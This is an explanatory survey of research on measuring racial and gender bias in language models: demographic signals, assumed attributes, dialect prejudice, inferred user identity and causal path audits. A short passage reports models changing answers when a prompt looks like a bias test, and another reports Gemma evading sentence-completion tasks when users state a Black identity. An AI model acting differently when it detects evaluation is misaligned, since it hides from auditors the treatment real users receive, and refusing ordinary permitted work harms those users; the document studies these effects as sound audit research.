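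Other signals of race carry other associations. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary or legal advice. They signalled the user's race through a first name, dialect, earlier conversations with the model, or an explicit statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two of these signals produced racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. An auditor using only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the gap's direction in 32% of cases.

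We can't tell from this which signal gives the right answer. Dialect changes the wording of the request, and earlier conversations add text on other topics, so neither changes race alone. Some signals are also weak. GPT-5.2 inferred that the user was Black in only 9% to 36% of cases when it was given a first name typical of Black Americans and allowed to answer "unknown", depending on which list the name came from. The inference seems to matter, though. GPT-5.2's salary recommendations differed by about $1,239 between the races it inferred, but by only $238 (not statistically significant) between the races that Tonneau and colleagues meant to signal.

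### Facts the model assumes

A language model in effect assumes facts about a person that the prompt does not state, called imputed attributes. If the auditor changes a stated fact, these assumed facts may change too, even if the signal used has no other associations.

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, 2023) proposed using language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments. In one example, a model chooses between two applicants for a dishwashing job, with or without a minimum wage of $15 an hour. A later version, co-written by Apostolos Filippas and Benjamin Manning, repeats this with 43 models. The minimum wage raised the hired worker's pay by $1.31 an hour when the prompt didn't mention typical pay, and by $1.98 when it gave a typical wage of $12. The likely explanation, which the paper credits to Gui and Toubia, is that without a stated typical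 wage, the model infers one from what the applicants ask for. The minimum wage raises what they ask for, so it also raises the inferred typical wage.

Gui and Toubia's study of grocery shopping shows how badly this can distort a result. Raising the price changed the past price that GPT-4o-mini assumed, and it also led the model to assume that a competing product cost more and that the product being priced had more days left before it expired. These things may well go together in real shops, but an experiment on price should hold them constant.

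Gui and Toubia then compared the model's purchases with the answers of about 1,000 Americans, at prices from zero to twice the regular price. The people bought less as the price rose. The model's demand curve was an inverted U, so over part of the range a higher price made it more likely to buy. The curve kept this shape after they excluded the price of zero, which may have been rare in the model's training text. A very low price may have suggested that the product was about to expire, or that it was overpriced next to an even cheaper competitor, but the experiment doesn't establish which of these mattered.

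Horton and his co-authors reply that people fill in missing facts too. A human manager who isn't told the going rate for dishwashers would probably also guess it from the applicants' requests. Because the experimenter did randomise the minimum wage, they regard the problem as one of external validity, meaning whether a result carries over to other settings. This seems right for the wage example but less convincing for the shopper's past purchases, because the simulated shopper has no past except the one the model assumes.

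### Detecting a change in the simulated person

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give a formal account of the problem. Suppose a researcher asks a model to play a 30-year-old man and rate a health coach. Let $L$ be the facts in the prompt (his age and sex), $X$ everything else about him, $A$ the coach he gets, and $Y$ his rating. In a real experiment, the average rating of coach $a$ is

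$$\sum_x E[Y \mid A=a, x, L]\,P(x \mid L).$$

The people are the same whichever coach they get, so $P(x \mid L)$ does not depend on $a$. A language model instead produces

$$\sum_x E[Y \mid A=a, x, L]\,P(x \mid A=a, L).$$

The model has learned from text about a world where people choose their coaches. If serious athletes tend to prefer technical advice, a technical coach makes the model more likely to play an athlete.

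Suppose, hypothetically, that athletes rate any coach 6 out of 10 and other men rate any coach 8, so neither coach is better. The model plays an athlete 80% of the time when rating the technical coach and 20% of the time when rating the other. The technical coach's average rating is $0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 8 = 6.4$, and the other's is 7.6. The researcher sees a 1.2-point difference between the coaches, which comes entirely from the model playing different men.

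Lin and colleagues also derive the size of this bias. Write $\mu_{a,a'}$ for the average rating of coach $a$ by the kind of men the model plays with coach $a'$. If we take the true effect over an equal mixture of the two populations, then

$$\text{observed effect} = \text{true effect} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{1,1}-\mu_{1,0}) + (\mu_{0,1}-\mu_{0,0})\big].$$

Each bracketed difference keeps the coach the same and changes only the men. If $a = 1$ denotes the technical coach, both differences are −1.2 in the example, so the bias is −1.2 and the true effect is zero.

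Nobody can observe everything the model assumes about the man, so Lin and colleagues use negative control outcomes, which are outcomes that the treatment should not affect. A coach cannot change a client's race. If the model gives a different distribution of races when asked about the client after each conversation, the conversations must have changed the person it is simulating. For a negative control $Z$, the measure is the total variation distance,

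$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z \big|P(z \mid A=1, L) - P(z \mid A=0, L)\big|,$$

which is 0 if the distributions match and 1 if they don't overlap. (It is unrelated to the "total variation" that measures an observed disparity.) In the coaching example, being an athlete would have a TVD of 0.6.

The experiments covered six models: two versions of Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-4-31B, the much smaller Gemma-3-4B, and Gemini 3 Flash. In one experiment, simulated people read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then answered a survey question about illegal immigration. In two others, they discussed a book or film with a recommender that praised or criticized it. The negative controls included race, citizenship and political party. Most models were tested with 100 simulated people and 30 trials per person under each condition, but Gemini was tested with only 10 people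 and 5 trials each.

Most of the models showed substantial shifts. The exceptions included GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B in the film experiment. Lin and colleagues attribute these models' smaller shifts to a weaker ability to infer what kind of person fits a conversation. If so, better models may shift more, although Gemma-3-4B had the largest shift in the survey.

Small samples exaggerate the TVD. With 30 answers per condition to an evenly split yes-or-no question, chance alone would give an average TVD of about 0.10. Some of the survey's negative controls were opinions on other issues, such as gun violence, which a statement about immigration might shift in a real person. Race is safer in that respect, but a simulated reader's race might barely change even if other relevant traits do.

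To reduce the shift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated person for more facts under both conditions, pick one set of answers at random, and add it to the description used in both. They then measure the TVD again and repeat with new questions if it is still too high. In the coaching example, this would mean deciding whether the man is an athlete before he meets either coach.

The method often worked, but GPT-OSS-20B barely improved in the conversations. In the survey, adding general facts such as region, income, education and marital status initially increased the shift for several models. Adding questions closely related to the topic, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants, reduced it. The estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that the original estimates were partly wrong but doesn't prove that the final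 ones are right.

### When the changed fact is race

These studies change something that happens to a simulated person, such as a price or a conversation, whereas a fairness audit changes a fact about the person. Unlike a price, which can't affect someone's past purchases, a protected attribute can affect other facts about them.

Suppose a lender asks a model to decide on loan applications that don't state income. The model approves an application with probability

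$$0.3 + 0.05\,x + 0.4\,h,$$

where $x$ is 1 for a white-sounding name and 0 for a Black-sounding one, and $h$ is 1 if the model in effect assumes a high income. It assumes this for 60% of the white names and 40% of the Black names. The approval rates are 59% and 46%, a gap of 13 percentage points. If every application stated the same income, the gap would be 5.

The model's assumption about income may be the bias that the auditor wants to measure. Race can affect income, so the assumed income is a mediator in the model's representation of the world, and it would be a mistake to apply Lin and colleagues' reasoning directly and dismiss the other 8 points as confounding. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that income can be separated from race. Black applicants face the whole 13-point gap if the lender's real forms leave out income, but the 5-point gap is more relevant if the forms always include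 it.

The 8 points are also hard to defend as a business-necessity path. Lenders have good reason to consider an applicant's income, but here the model infers it from a name. In a causal diagram of the applicants, the mediator is their actual income. The model still treats two applicants with the same income differently because of their names, so all 13 points are a direct effect of the name.

If the women's names in an audit are mostly Linda and Barbara, and the men's are Liam and Noah, a model may assume that the women are older. Being a woman doesn't make anyone older, so a gap caused by assumed age is a poor measure of sex bias. The gap is still an effect of the names, though, and it might harm real women named Linda.

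Auditors could use a negative control by asking the model to estimate each applicant's age, which neither race nor sex affects. A difference between the groups would be a warning that the names signal something besides race or sex. Assumed income wouldn't work as a control, because a difference in it may be part of the effect of race. Even with a suitable control, the model's answer to a separate question doesn't show that it used the same assumption when it made the decision.

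### What the remedies cost

Stating more facts in the prompt leaves the model less to assume, but Gui and Toubia found that it can also make the simulated person behave less like a real one. When they specified the shopper's demographics, the demand curve improved but did not match the human one. When they also fixed the price of a competing product, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and never otherwise, whereas real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price. In another test, they expanded each shopper's description from 14 traits to 30. The model's predictions improved at first and then got worse, perhaps because it gave too much weight to traits that rarely matter in a shop.

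Stating more facts in the prompt also changes what a fairness audit measures. Adding income to every loan application would remove the 8 points that came from assumed income and hide the model's assumption. That is reasonable only if the lender's real applications contain the same facts.

Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment. They argue that a prompt giving a price is ambiguous, because the question could be about purchases when the price happens to have that value or when someone sets it. They told models that the price was random, gave its range, and asked them to predict what a customer would do. This cut the average error by 1% to over 60%, depending on the model. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the predicted probability of a purchase fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still large.

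Revealing the design makes sense for predicting people's behavior, but much less sense for learning how a model treats applicants, because an employer would never write in a screening prompt that someone had assigned the names at random. Disguising the audit keeps the prompt realistic but makes the results less precise. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised hiring rankings, the confidence interval for the racial gap initially ran from −0.15 to +0.20 positions, and they had to add 12,000 candidate slots to narrow it to between −0.04 and +0.06.

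Using many names keeps one unusual name from skewing the results, but it does not separate the effect of race from that of class. Tonneau and colleagues used three lists with few names in common, and the models' responses to them were correlated at about 0.99. The results therefore don't depend on the particular list, but the correlation would be just as high if the Black names on every list suggested a lower class. An auditor could choose Black and white names that suggest similar backgrounds, but on Gaddis's evidence, the Black names would then be harder to recognise as Black.

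Stating race or gender removes the model's associations with particular names, but not its associations with the group. It can also change the size of the gap. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for outcomes such as a promotion or a loan. Each pair of applications appeared twice, with the genders swapped. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time when the application stated gender and included a name, and 54.1% of the time with the name alone. White candidates had a very small disadvantage that disappeared when only names indicated ethnicity. Few job applications state race, so an audit that states it may find a gap that real applicants would not face, or miss one that they would.

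Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic signals and reporting the result for each separately. A name's other associations are less of a problem for a company that wants to know how its own applicants will fare, because the application of a real woman named Lakisha would have them too. They matter much more if the company has to show whether its model is responding to her race or to her apparent class.

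## How can a protected attribute affect the output when the prompt never states it?

A prompt that leaves out a person's race or sex often contains clues to it, such as dialect, spelling or hobbies. A language model can infer the attribute from these clues, and associations it learned in training can then connect the inferred attribute to an outcome. Write $C$ for the cue, $B$ for the attribute the model in effect infers, and $Y$ for the decision. If the cue works only through the inference, replacing cue $c_0$ with $c_1$ changes the probability of the decision by

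$$\big[P(B{=}1 \mid c_1) - P(B{=}1 \mid c_0)\big] \times \big[P(Y{=}1 \mid B{=}1) - P(Y{=}1 \mid B{=}0)\big].$$

Suppose a tenant-screening model infers that the writer is Black for 80% of messages in one dialect and 10% of messages in another. It also rejects people it infers are Black 5 percentage points more often. Writing in the first dialect instead of the second then raises the rejection rate by $(0.8 - 0.1) \times 5 = 3.5$ percentage points. The effect would disappear if the model couldn't infer race or if the inference didn't affect its decision.

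A cue can also affect the output without any inference about the person. A model might mark down informal spelling regardless of what it infers about the writer. Most experiments change the cue and record the output, so they measure the combined effect of both routes.

### Dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. They used tweets in African American English (AAE) and Standard American English, including 2,019 AAE tweets paired with standard versions that had the same meaning. For example, "I be so happy" was paired with "I am so happy". They put each tweet into a prompt such as "A person who says this tends to be" and compared the probabilities that 12 models, from GPT-2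 to GPT-4, gave to various next words.

The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with African American English (AAE) were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans instead, the top adjectives included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". The models also matched AAE speakers to less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for AAE and 62.1% for standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for AAE and 22.8% for standard English. These figures show the direction of an association, but they are weak evidence of how a model would treat a full case file, which contains much more than a tweet.

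The headline figures also pool the matched tweets with unmatched ones, which differ in topic as well as dialect, although Hofmann and colleagues report similar results for both. They also tested whether a general bias against dialects or against departures from standard English could explain the results, and neither did so adequately. Individual features of AAE, such as "finna" for the near future, evoked the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly. These findings make an inference about race more plausible, but they don't show that the models represented the speakers as Black.

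Larger models were better at processing African American English (AAE) and showed stronger stereotypes about its speakers, but weaker stereotypes about African Americans when the prompt named them. Training on human feedback also mainly reduced stereotypes about African Americans when they were named. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which had this training. For AAE speakers, it rose from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a statistically significant change.

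Those models are now old. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested three 2024 models (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model) on the same matched tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits and still gave the AAE versions worse ratings for intelligence, politeness and articulation. The gaps grew when both versions appeared side by side, as they might when a model ranks candidates.

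Unlike Hofmann and colleagues, Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect made the bias worse. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found the same for German in ten models. However, Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, while the later studies named a dialect or its speakers, so the results are not directly comparable. A model could learn to avoid insulting African Americans and still rate a labelled dialect as inarticulate. But *Aligning to What?* (2025), which used Hofmann and colleagues' method, found that every model it tested associated unfavourable traits with African Americans even when the prompt named them. So not every model gives polite answers about a named group and hostile answers about its dialect. Kondapally and colleagues also asked about the tweet, not its author, so a rating of "unsophisticated" may partly reflect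 the informal wording.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared stating a user's identity with implying it through dialect. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete about 2,200 sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user first said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man and a sales executive. Other prompts gave the instruction in African American English (AAE) or Singaporean English, with no biography. Gemma evaded the task, usually by asking for a fuller prompt, 630 times when the user said he was Black and 116 times when the instruction was in AAE.

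Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training reacts to explicit mentions of identity but not to dialect. However, Gemma evaded the task only 95 times when the instruction was in standard English with no biography, so the dialect made little difference. It also evaded the task 848 times in total for the white and Singaporean biographies. Much of the contrast between explicit mentions and dialect may therefore come from adding any biography, and the rest from saying "Black" in it.

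The results also depend on how well the test sentences represent the dialect. Haq and Saldías wrote only one instruction in each dialect, with help from a language model. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends Hofmann and colleagues' method to Nigerian English and housing decisions. It has a model write the Nigerian versions and two native speakers check them. The paper acknowledges that these sentences reflect what a model has learned about the dialects. An auditor who uses such sentences may be measuring the response to a stereotyped version of a dialect.

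### Guessing who the user is

People who use a chatbot for advice rarely describe themselves, but the model may adapt to who it thinks they are. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, call this implicit personalisation. An American who asks "what color is a football?" probably has a brown one in mind, and the spelling is a clue. In their causal diagram, the text $X$ gives rise to its meaning $S$ and to the user's inferred background $B$, and both affect the answer:

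$$X \to S \to Y, \qquad X \to B \to Y.$$

Nobody can set $B$ directly without knowing where the model represents it. Jin and colleagues therefore rewrite each prompt in another style, keep the meaning fixed, and attribute any systematic change in the answers to $B$. They call this an indirect intervention. They note that the model may infer a different background from the one the style is meant to signal, which would make the measured effect too small. But the diagram has no direct arrow from style to the answer, so if a model responds to the style itself, they count that as personalisation.

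Seven models answered 1,650 questions in both American and British English, and all seven gave significantly different answers to the two versions. The test checks whether the answers fall below a preset level of similarity, so ordinary sensitivity to wording could contribute to this result. Yang and colleagues found with medical questions that paraphrasing alone can change many answers.

In another test, GPT-4 rewrote 518 essay questions in AAE and in the style of someone learning English. The seven models wrote essays in response, and an automatic scorer graded them. Jin and colleagues report a disparity only in Alpaca, an early open model. But their stated rule is to flag a model if any of the three comparisons between styles has a $p$-value below 0.017, which by their own figures would flag six of the seven. The direction of the differences varied between models. The rewriting also didn't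 always preserve the meaning. For example, an instruction to use specific reasons in one standard question became just "Why you say that?" in the AAE version.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, looked for the user's inferred identity in the internal activations of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They built 14,000 conversations in which a simulated user asks for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some users mention only neutral things, such as bread, and others mention things stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup. Neplenbroek and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the user's group from the model's activations.

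After conversations about stereotypically Asian things, the probe classified Gemma's user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. The models almost never named the stereotyped group when the user asked "What is my race?", so an auditor who relied on direct questions would have missed the assumption. Less direct questions sometimes revealed it, as when Llama wrote a story about the user's own culture that featured Korean street food and K-pop.

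Stating an identity didn't always correct the model's inference about the user. When users introduced themselves as white and then mentioned stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe read the stereotyped group from Gemma's activations more often than the stated one. Llama's activations indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations where the user's interests clashed with their stated gender.

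A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Neplenbroek and colleagues also inserted the words "I think the race of this user is" before reading the activations, which may have prompted a guess that the model would not otherwise have made. Their better evidence comes from changing the activations. Shifting them towards the user's stated group made the models mention that group more often, so the representation can affect answers. Shifting them towards "no information" failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more.

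A clue can affect the output without describing the person. In *Guilt by Association* (2026), nine models guessed someone's gender after a sentence containing a gendered concept. When a concept associated with women merely appeared in the scene, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all the concepts, this effect was 73% as large as when the sentence linked the concept to the person. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) asked ten newer models, including Claude Fable 5, to guess a child's gender from misspelt sentences about things such as a doll or a Superman figure. The results varied widely between models.

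Guessing that a child with a doll is a girl is not in itself discrimination, but it becomes a problem when people get worse treatment as a result. *It's How You Ask* (2026) comes closer to testing for worse treatment by comparing answers to prompts in writing styles associated with women and with men. Prompts with more hedges, tag questions and expressive adjectives got less sophisticated and less formal answers. The paper rules out two explanations, that the models simply copy the prompt's complexity and that they react to names in the sign-off. The models may still be responding to the hedging itself without inferring gender, which is harder to rule out, but women who write this way would get simpler answers in either case.

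Chatbots increasingly have a more direct source of information in their memory of earlier conversations. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* that this memory may already include a user's sex or origin. The model's full input may then contain the attribute even when the user's latest message doesn't state it.

### When the prompt looks like a bias test

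If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, an audit may miss effects that ordinary users experience. The tied rankings in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit were a possible sign of this. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) changed the framing of a pronoun test, for instance by making it obvious that the test was about gender. For most models, this changed the chosen pronoun in roughly half the cases, commonly from "he" to "they". But "they" is a sensible answer to an explicit question about someone whose gender is unknown, so the models may have answered a different question.

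*Value Leakage* (2026) provides a cleaner intervention, though for a different bias. It studies whether models' own values distort their answers in a task about donations. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the distortion in almost every model tested. Without the note, most models gave little sign of suspecting a test, although the summaries of their reasoning may have omitted such suspicions. Racial or gender bias may not respond the same way, but auditors have good reason to try the note in their own tests.

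The choice of task can also hide a model's bias, even when the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. Sorokovikova and colleagues found negligible differences when they gave models various personas and tested them on factual questions. They found larger differences when the model graded a user's answer, and pronounced ones when it gave advice on salary negotiations. A persona has little bearing on a chemistry question, but a model can easily give women and men different salary advice.

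### From an attribute to an outcome

The other half of the channel is the link from an inferred attribute to an occupation, a trait or a decision. Li and colleagues attribute this link to how sentences are selected into the training text. Suppose there are 400 sentences, 100 for each combination of a man or a woman with "CEO" or "secretary". Gender and occupation are independent in this collection. If the training text includes only 90 of the sentences about male CEOs, 30 about female CEOs, 30 about male secretaries and 90 about female secretaries, then 75% of its sentences about CEOs are about men. With $S = 1$ marking the included sentences, gender and occupation are dependent given $S = 1$, even though neither causes the other.

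Li and colleagues assume that a model learns this pattern, and they draw a diagram of its internal representations. The diagram includes the social category (such as gender), the "entity" (such as a driver) and the "scenario" (such as an accident). Entity and scenario together produce a "social-agnostic fact", for example that a driver is more likely than a passenger to have an accident. The diagram also includes "social-salient text", which describes the same situation with the gender included. The decision depends directly on both the fact and this text.

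Gender can therefore affect the decision in two ways. One is through gendered text, as when the model reads "she" and picks the teacher over the driver. The other is through the supposedly neutral fact, because selection has tied gender to occupations and settings. A judgement about drivers may then reflect assumptions about men even if no gendered word appears.

In this diagram, Li and colleagues treat the prompt as a second selection, because a user can choose its text but can't set the model's internal representations. The variable PPC, for "prompt properly considered", equals 1 when the model takes the prompt fully into account. A well-designed prompt would then select among the model's existing associations to cancel those that came from the corpus.

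They propose three kinds of instruction. In the examples, a driver gave a teacher a lift, "but she had an accident on the way".

| Strategy | Example | What should become independent of gender |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage neutral facts | Tell the model which of the two is more likely to have had an accident | The neutral fact |
| Counteract the association | Tell it to assume that men and women are equally common in both jobs | The occupation and the setting |
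| Discourage gendered text | Tell it not to use gender information | The gendered text |

Write $A$ for gender, $F$ for the neutral fact, $E$ and $K$ for the entity and scenario, and $T$ for the gendered text. Li and colleagues' theorem is that if

$$F \perp A, \qquad E \perp A, \qquad K \perp A, \qquad T \perp A,$$

all given $S = 1$ and $\text{PPC} = 1$, then the decision satisfies $Y \perp A$ under the same conditions. The proof is short. The decision has only two direct causes, $F$ and $T$, and since neither depends on gender, the decision can't either.

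The last step doesn't follow, because two variables can each be independent of gender and still reveal it together. Suppose the neutral fact points to the driver or the teacher equally often, whichever pronoun is used, and the gendered-text representation records only whether the pronoun fits the stereotype of the person the fact points to. The representation then records a fit half the time for either pronoun, so it is independent of gender. But the fact and the representation together determine the pronoun exactly, so a model could base its whole decision on it. The theorem needs the stronger condition that $F$ and $T$ are jointly independent of $A$.

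Even with that repair, the conditions assume most of what the theorem concludes. The gendered text contains the word "she", so its representation can be independent of gender only if the model has in effect discarded that word. Nobody can check this from outside the model, and telling a model to ignore gender doesn't ensure that it will. The theorem also assumes that a well-trained and well-aligned model has learned the dependence in its training data and uses it when reasoning, which Li and colleagues call a mild assumption. They accept that prompts may not fully meet any of the conditions, so the support for the strategies comes from experiments.

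### Testing the strategies

WinoBias, a test from 2018, consists of sentences like the one about the driver. In half of them, the pronoun matches the stereotype for the right answer. The gap in accuracy between the two halves measures bias. In the harder version, which requires knowledge of the world, GPT-4 was right on 97.96% of the stereotypical sentences and 82.50% of the others, a gap of 15.47 points after rounding.

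Li and colleagues then replaced the pronoun with each occupation in turn and asked the model which sentence was more likely in real life. They put its answer into the prompt, told the model to assume men and women were equally likely to hold either job, and asked the original question. GPT-4's gap fell to 2.17 points, and its accuracy on the anti-stereotypical sentences rose to 94.57%. The models tested date from 2023, so the size of the gap is mainly of historical interest.

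Claude 2, a weaker model, became less accurate overall as its gap narrowed. The gap fell from 24.56 to 1.09 points, but accuracy on the stereotypical sentences dropped from 92.13% to 75.17%, while accuracy on the others rose only from 67.57% to 74.08%.

Li and colleagues also tested the parts of the prompt separately. They counted how often GPT-4 answered the gender-free question correctly and then got the gendered one wrong, which suggests that the pronoun misled it. The rates below are for anti-stereotypical sentences. (The baseline has more errors here than in the main comparison.)

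| Prompt | Misled by the pronoun |
|---|---|
| Original question | 26.87% |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 25.78% |
| Neutral fact | 5.29% |
| Both | 1.76% |

Supplying the neutral fact accounted for most of the reduction in GPT-4's gap. When Claude 2 was told only not to use gender, its gap was 27.78 points, slightly larger than with no instruction. Adding the statement about equal numbers cut the gap to 4.16 points, even though the same kind of statement by itself had almost no effect on GPT-4. Evidently, which instruction helps depends on the model and the rest of the prompt.

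The success of the neutral fact is weak evidence for the diagram. The method shows the model its own answer to a question without a pronoun, then asks the same question with one, so the model can repeat the earlier answer without changing its associations. The method could still be useful in practice, and it also worked on other biases. On a question-answering test, it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 68.36% to 97.58% where the people differed in socio-economic status. But it requires a version of the question without the attribute, which is easy to write when the cue is a pronoun and much harder when the cue runs through every sentence, as in a letter in AAE.

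### Where the associations come from

Selection in the corpus is a plausible source of the associations, but there is little direct evidence for it. Hofmann and colleagues argue that models learn prejudice against AAE from web text, which includes parodies of the dialect. They suggest that developers have filtered out open racism and trained against it, but have done little about prejudice that never mentions race. This would explain why human feedback improved the models' descriptions of African Americans but not of AAE speakers. However, their experiments did not change the training data, so they did not directly test this explanation.

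Counts of what the training corpora contain give some support. Haq and Saldías cite Deas and colleagues, who found that African American English (AAE) makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets and that automatic quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate share of it. They also cite a study by Mire and colleagues of reward models, which score answers during later training. These models were on average 4 percentage points less accurate on AAE texts and often scored standard English higher. Scarcity could explain why a model misunderstands AAE, but not why it would associate AAE speakers with aggression, which depends on the content of the texts.

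Another approach compares a model before and after the training that follows pretraining. *Guilt by Association* finds that base models, which have only been pretrained, already shift towards a stereotyped pronoun. This shows that the association arises during pretraining, but not which texts produce it.

Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned models to give each AAE tweet the score that the model had given its standard version. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the gap on several traits, including intelligence and politeness, when the model rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it compared them side by side. Fine-tuning data can therefore weaken an association, but this doesn't show how the association arose. A stronger test would pretrain the same model on two corpora that differ only in how often a group appears with an outcome, and none of these studies does so.

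### Do the associations match the population?

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tests how accurately a model's associations reflect real-world statistics, which matters if someone defends those associations as accurate. Its benchmark has 169 tasks from ten US datasets on subjects such as income, health, education and crime. A typical task asks the model whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. The benchmark then compares the probability the model gives to each answer with the rate in a national survey. In a second version, the model estimates the rate directly.

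The score depends on the distance $D$ between the model's probabilities and the true ones, added up over the possible answers and averaged over the population:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \max\left(1 - \frac{D}{D_0},\, 0\right).$$

For a yes-or-no question, $D_0$ is the smaller of the distances for two uninformed strategies, giving both answers equal probability and always giving the more common answer. Suppose 10% of a group have diabetes and the model estimates 15%. Then $D$ is $0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10$. $D_0$ is 0.20, the distance for always answering "no", so the model scores 50.

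When models answered questions about individuals, the best average score was 22 for tasks with one known characteristic and 17 for tasks with two to five. When they estimated the rates directly, the best scores were 41 and 33. GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o4-mini did better than the open models on 63 selected tasks, but giving the overall average for everyone would have scored 46 on those tasks, more than any model achieved. Web search didn't help GPT-4.1 on 11 tasks where it had scored zero.

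Further training made little difference. Instruction-tuned models did about as well as their base versions, so the errors don't seem to come mainly from instruction tuning. Fine-tuning on samples of the true data brought only limited improvement. For three of the four datasets on which the models did best, the exact tables are online, so the models could have seen them in training. But Plečko and colleagues found no relation between a model's performance and a rough measure of whether it had seen the question before. The benchmark covers models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may score higher.

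The distance is the same whether a model makes two groups too different or too alike, so a low score doesn't show that the model exaggerates stereotypes. To find out whether it does, an analyst would have to compare the gap between groups in the model's answers with the gap in the survey. The choice of reference population also matters. *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (2023) compares how often models mention each of 127 countries with the number of English speakers there, because the models were trained on English text. Comparing mentions with total population instead would make India, for example, look more neglected.

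The benchmark undermines the defence that a model's associations are accurate, at least for the models it covers. It also gives analysts who lack real data a reason not to take the probabilities in the mediation formula, such as $P(w \mid x, z)$, from a language model's answers. Even an accurate association can be an unacceptable basis for a decision, as in the earlier example of the lender whose model infers an applicant's income from their name.

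## What have path-specific audits of language models found?

Most audits of language models report a single overall gap between groups. Two studies from 2026 instead divide the gap among causal paths. Plečko had ten models write stories about fictional Americans, then compared the effects of race and sex in the stories with the same effects in government surveys. Yu and colleagues had models score synthetic résumés, and separated the influence of sex and race through qualifications from their influence through names and addresses. Both studies report effects that an overall gap would not show, but some of these effects are probably due to how the studies measured the mediators.

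### Replacing real mechanisms with the model's own

Plečko's switch between real data and the model has a separate setting for each of three mechanisms, which produce a person's background (the protected attribute and confounders), mediators and outcome. If $s_Z$, $s_W$ and $s_Y$ are these settings, the formula from the shortlisting example becomes

$$\sum_{z,w} P^{s_Y}(Y = 1 \mid x, z, w)\, P^{s_W}(w \mid x', z)\, P^{s_Z}(z \mid x'').$$

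Each probability now comes from either the survey or the model. Let $C$ be the direct, indirect or spurious effect, with three letters for the sources of the background, mediators and outcome, in that order ($r$ for real and $m$ for model). The total change in the effect is then

$$C_{mmm} - C_{rrr} = (C_{rrm} - C_{rrr}) + (C_{rmm} - C_{rrm}) + (C_{mmm} - C_{rmm}).$$

The middle terms cancel, so the equation always holds. The first bracket is the change from replacing the outcome mechanism, the second from also replacing the mediators, and the third from replacing the background as well.

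The real data come from three 2023 US surveys, with 8,192 people sampled from each. These are the survey effects in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Comparison | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used marijuana in the past month | Black or Hispanic vs white | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.0 |
| Has diabetes | Black or Hispanic vs white | 5.7 ± 2.0 | 2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 |
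| Earns under $50,000 | Women vs men | 10.4 ± 1.9 | 0.3 ± 1.3 | 0.5 ± 2.7 |

In the marijuana study, the first prompt gives a real person's age, sex, race, education and income, and asks for a short story that also mentions whether the person used marijuana in the past month. The second prompt omits education and income, so the model has to supply those too. The third specifies only that the person is an adult living in the United States in 2023. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, then reads each story and answers a multiple-choice question about each fact the prompt left open. The answers form a table of fictional people, which the analyst treats as survey data to estimate the effects.

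### How far the stories differ from the surveys

Plečko labels each effect in the stories as amplified, dampened or reversed compared with the survey. Each model gets 27 labels, one for each combination of three effects, three surveys and three stages. Depending on the model, 15% to 44% of the labels are amplifications and 7% to 44% are reversals. Qwen 3.5 27B has the most reversals, while the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B is one of the two models with the fewest.

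These percentages seem to include effects that favour the protected group, for which amplification means a larger advantage. The paper describes them as percentages of the effects that disadvantage the group. Only seven of the nine survey effects do so, which would give 21 labels per model, but the published percentages match fractions of 27, not 21.

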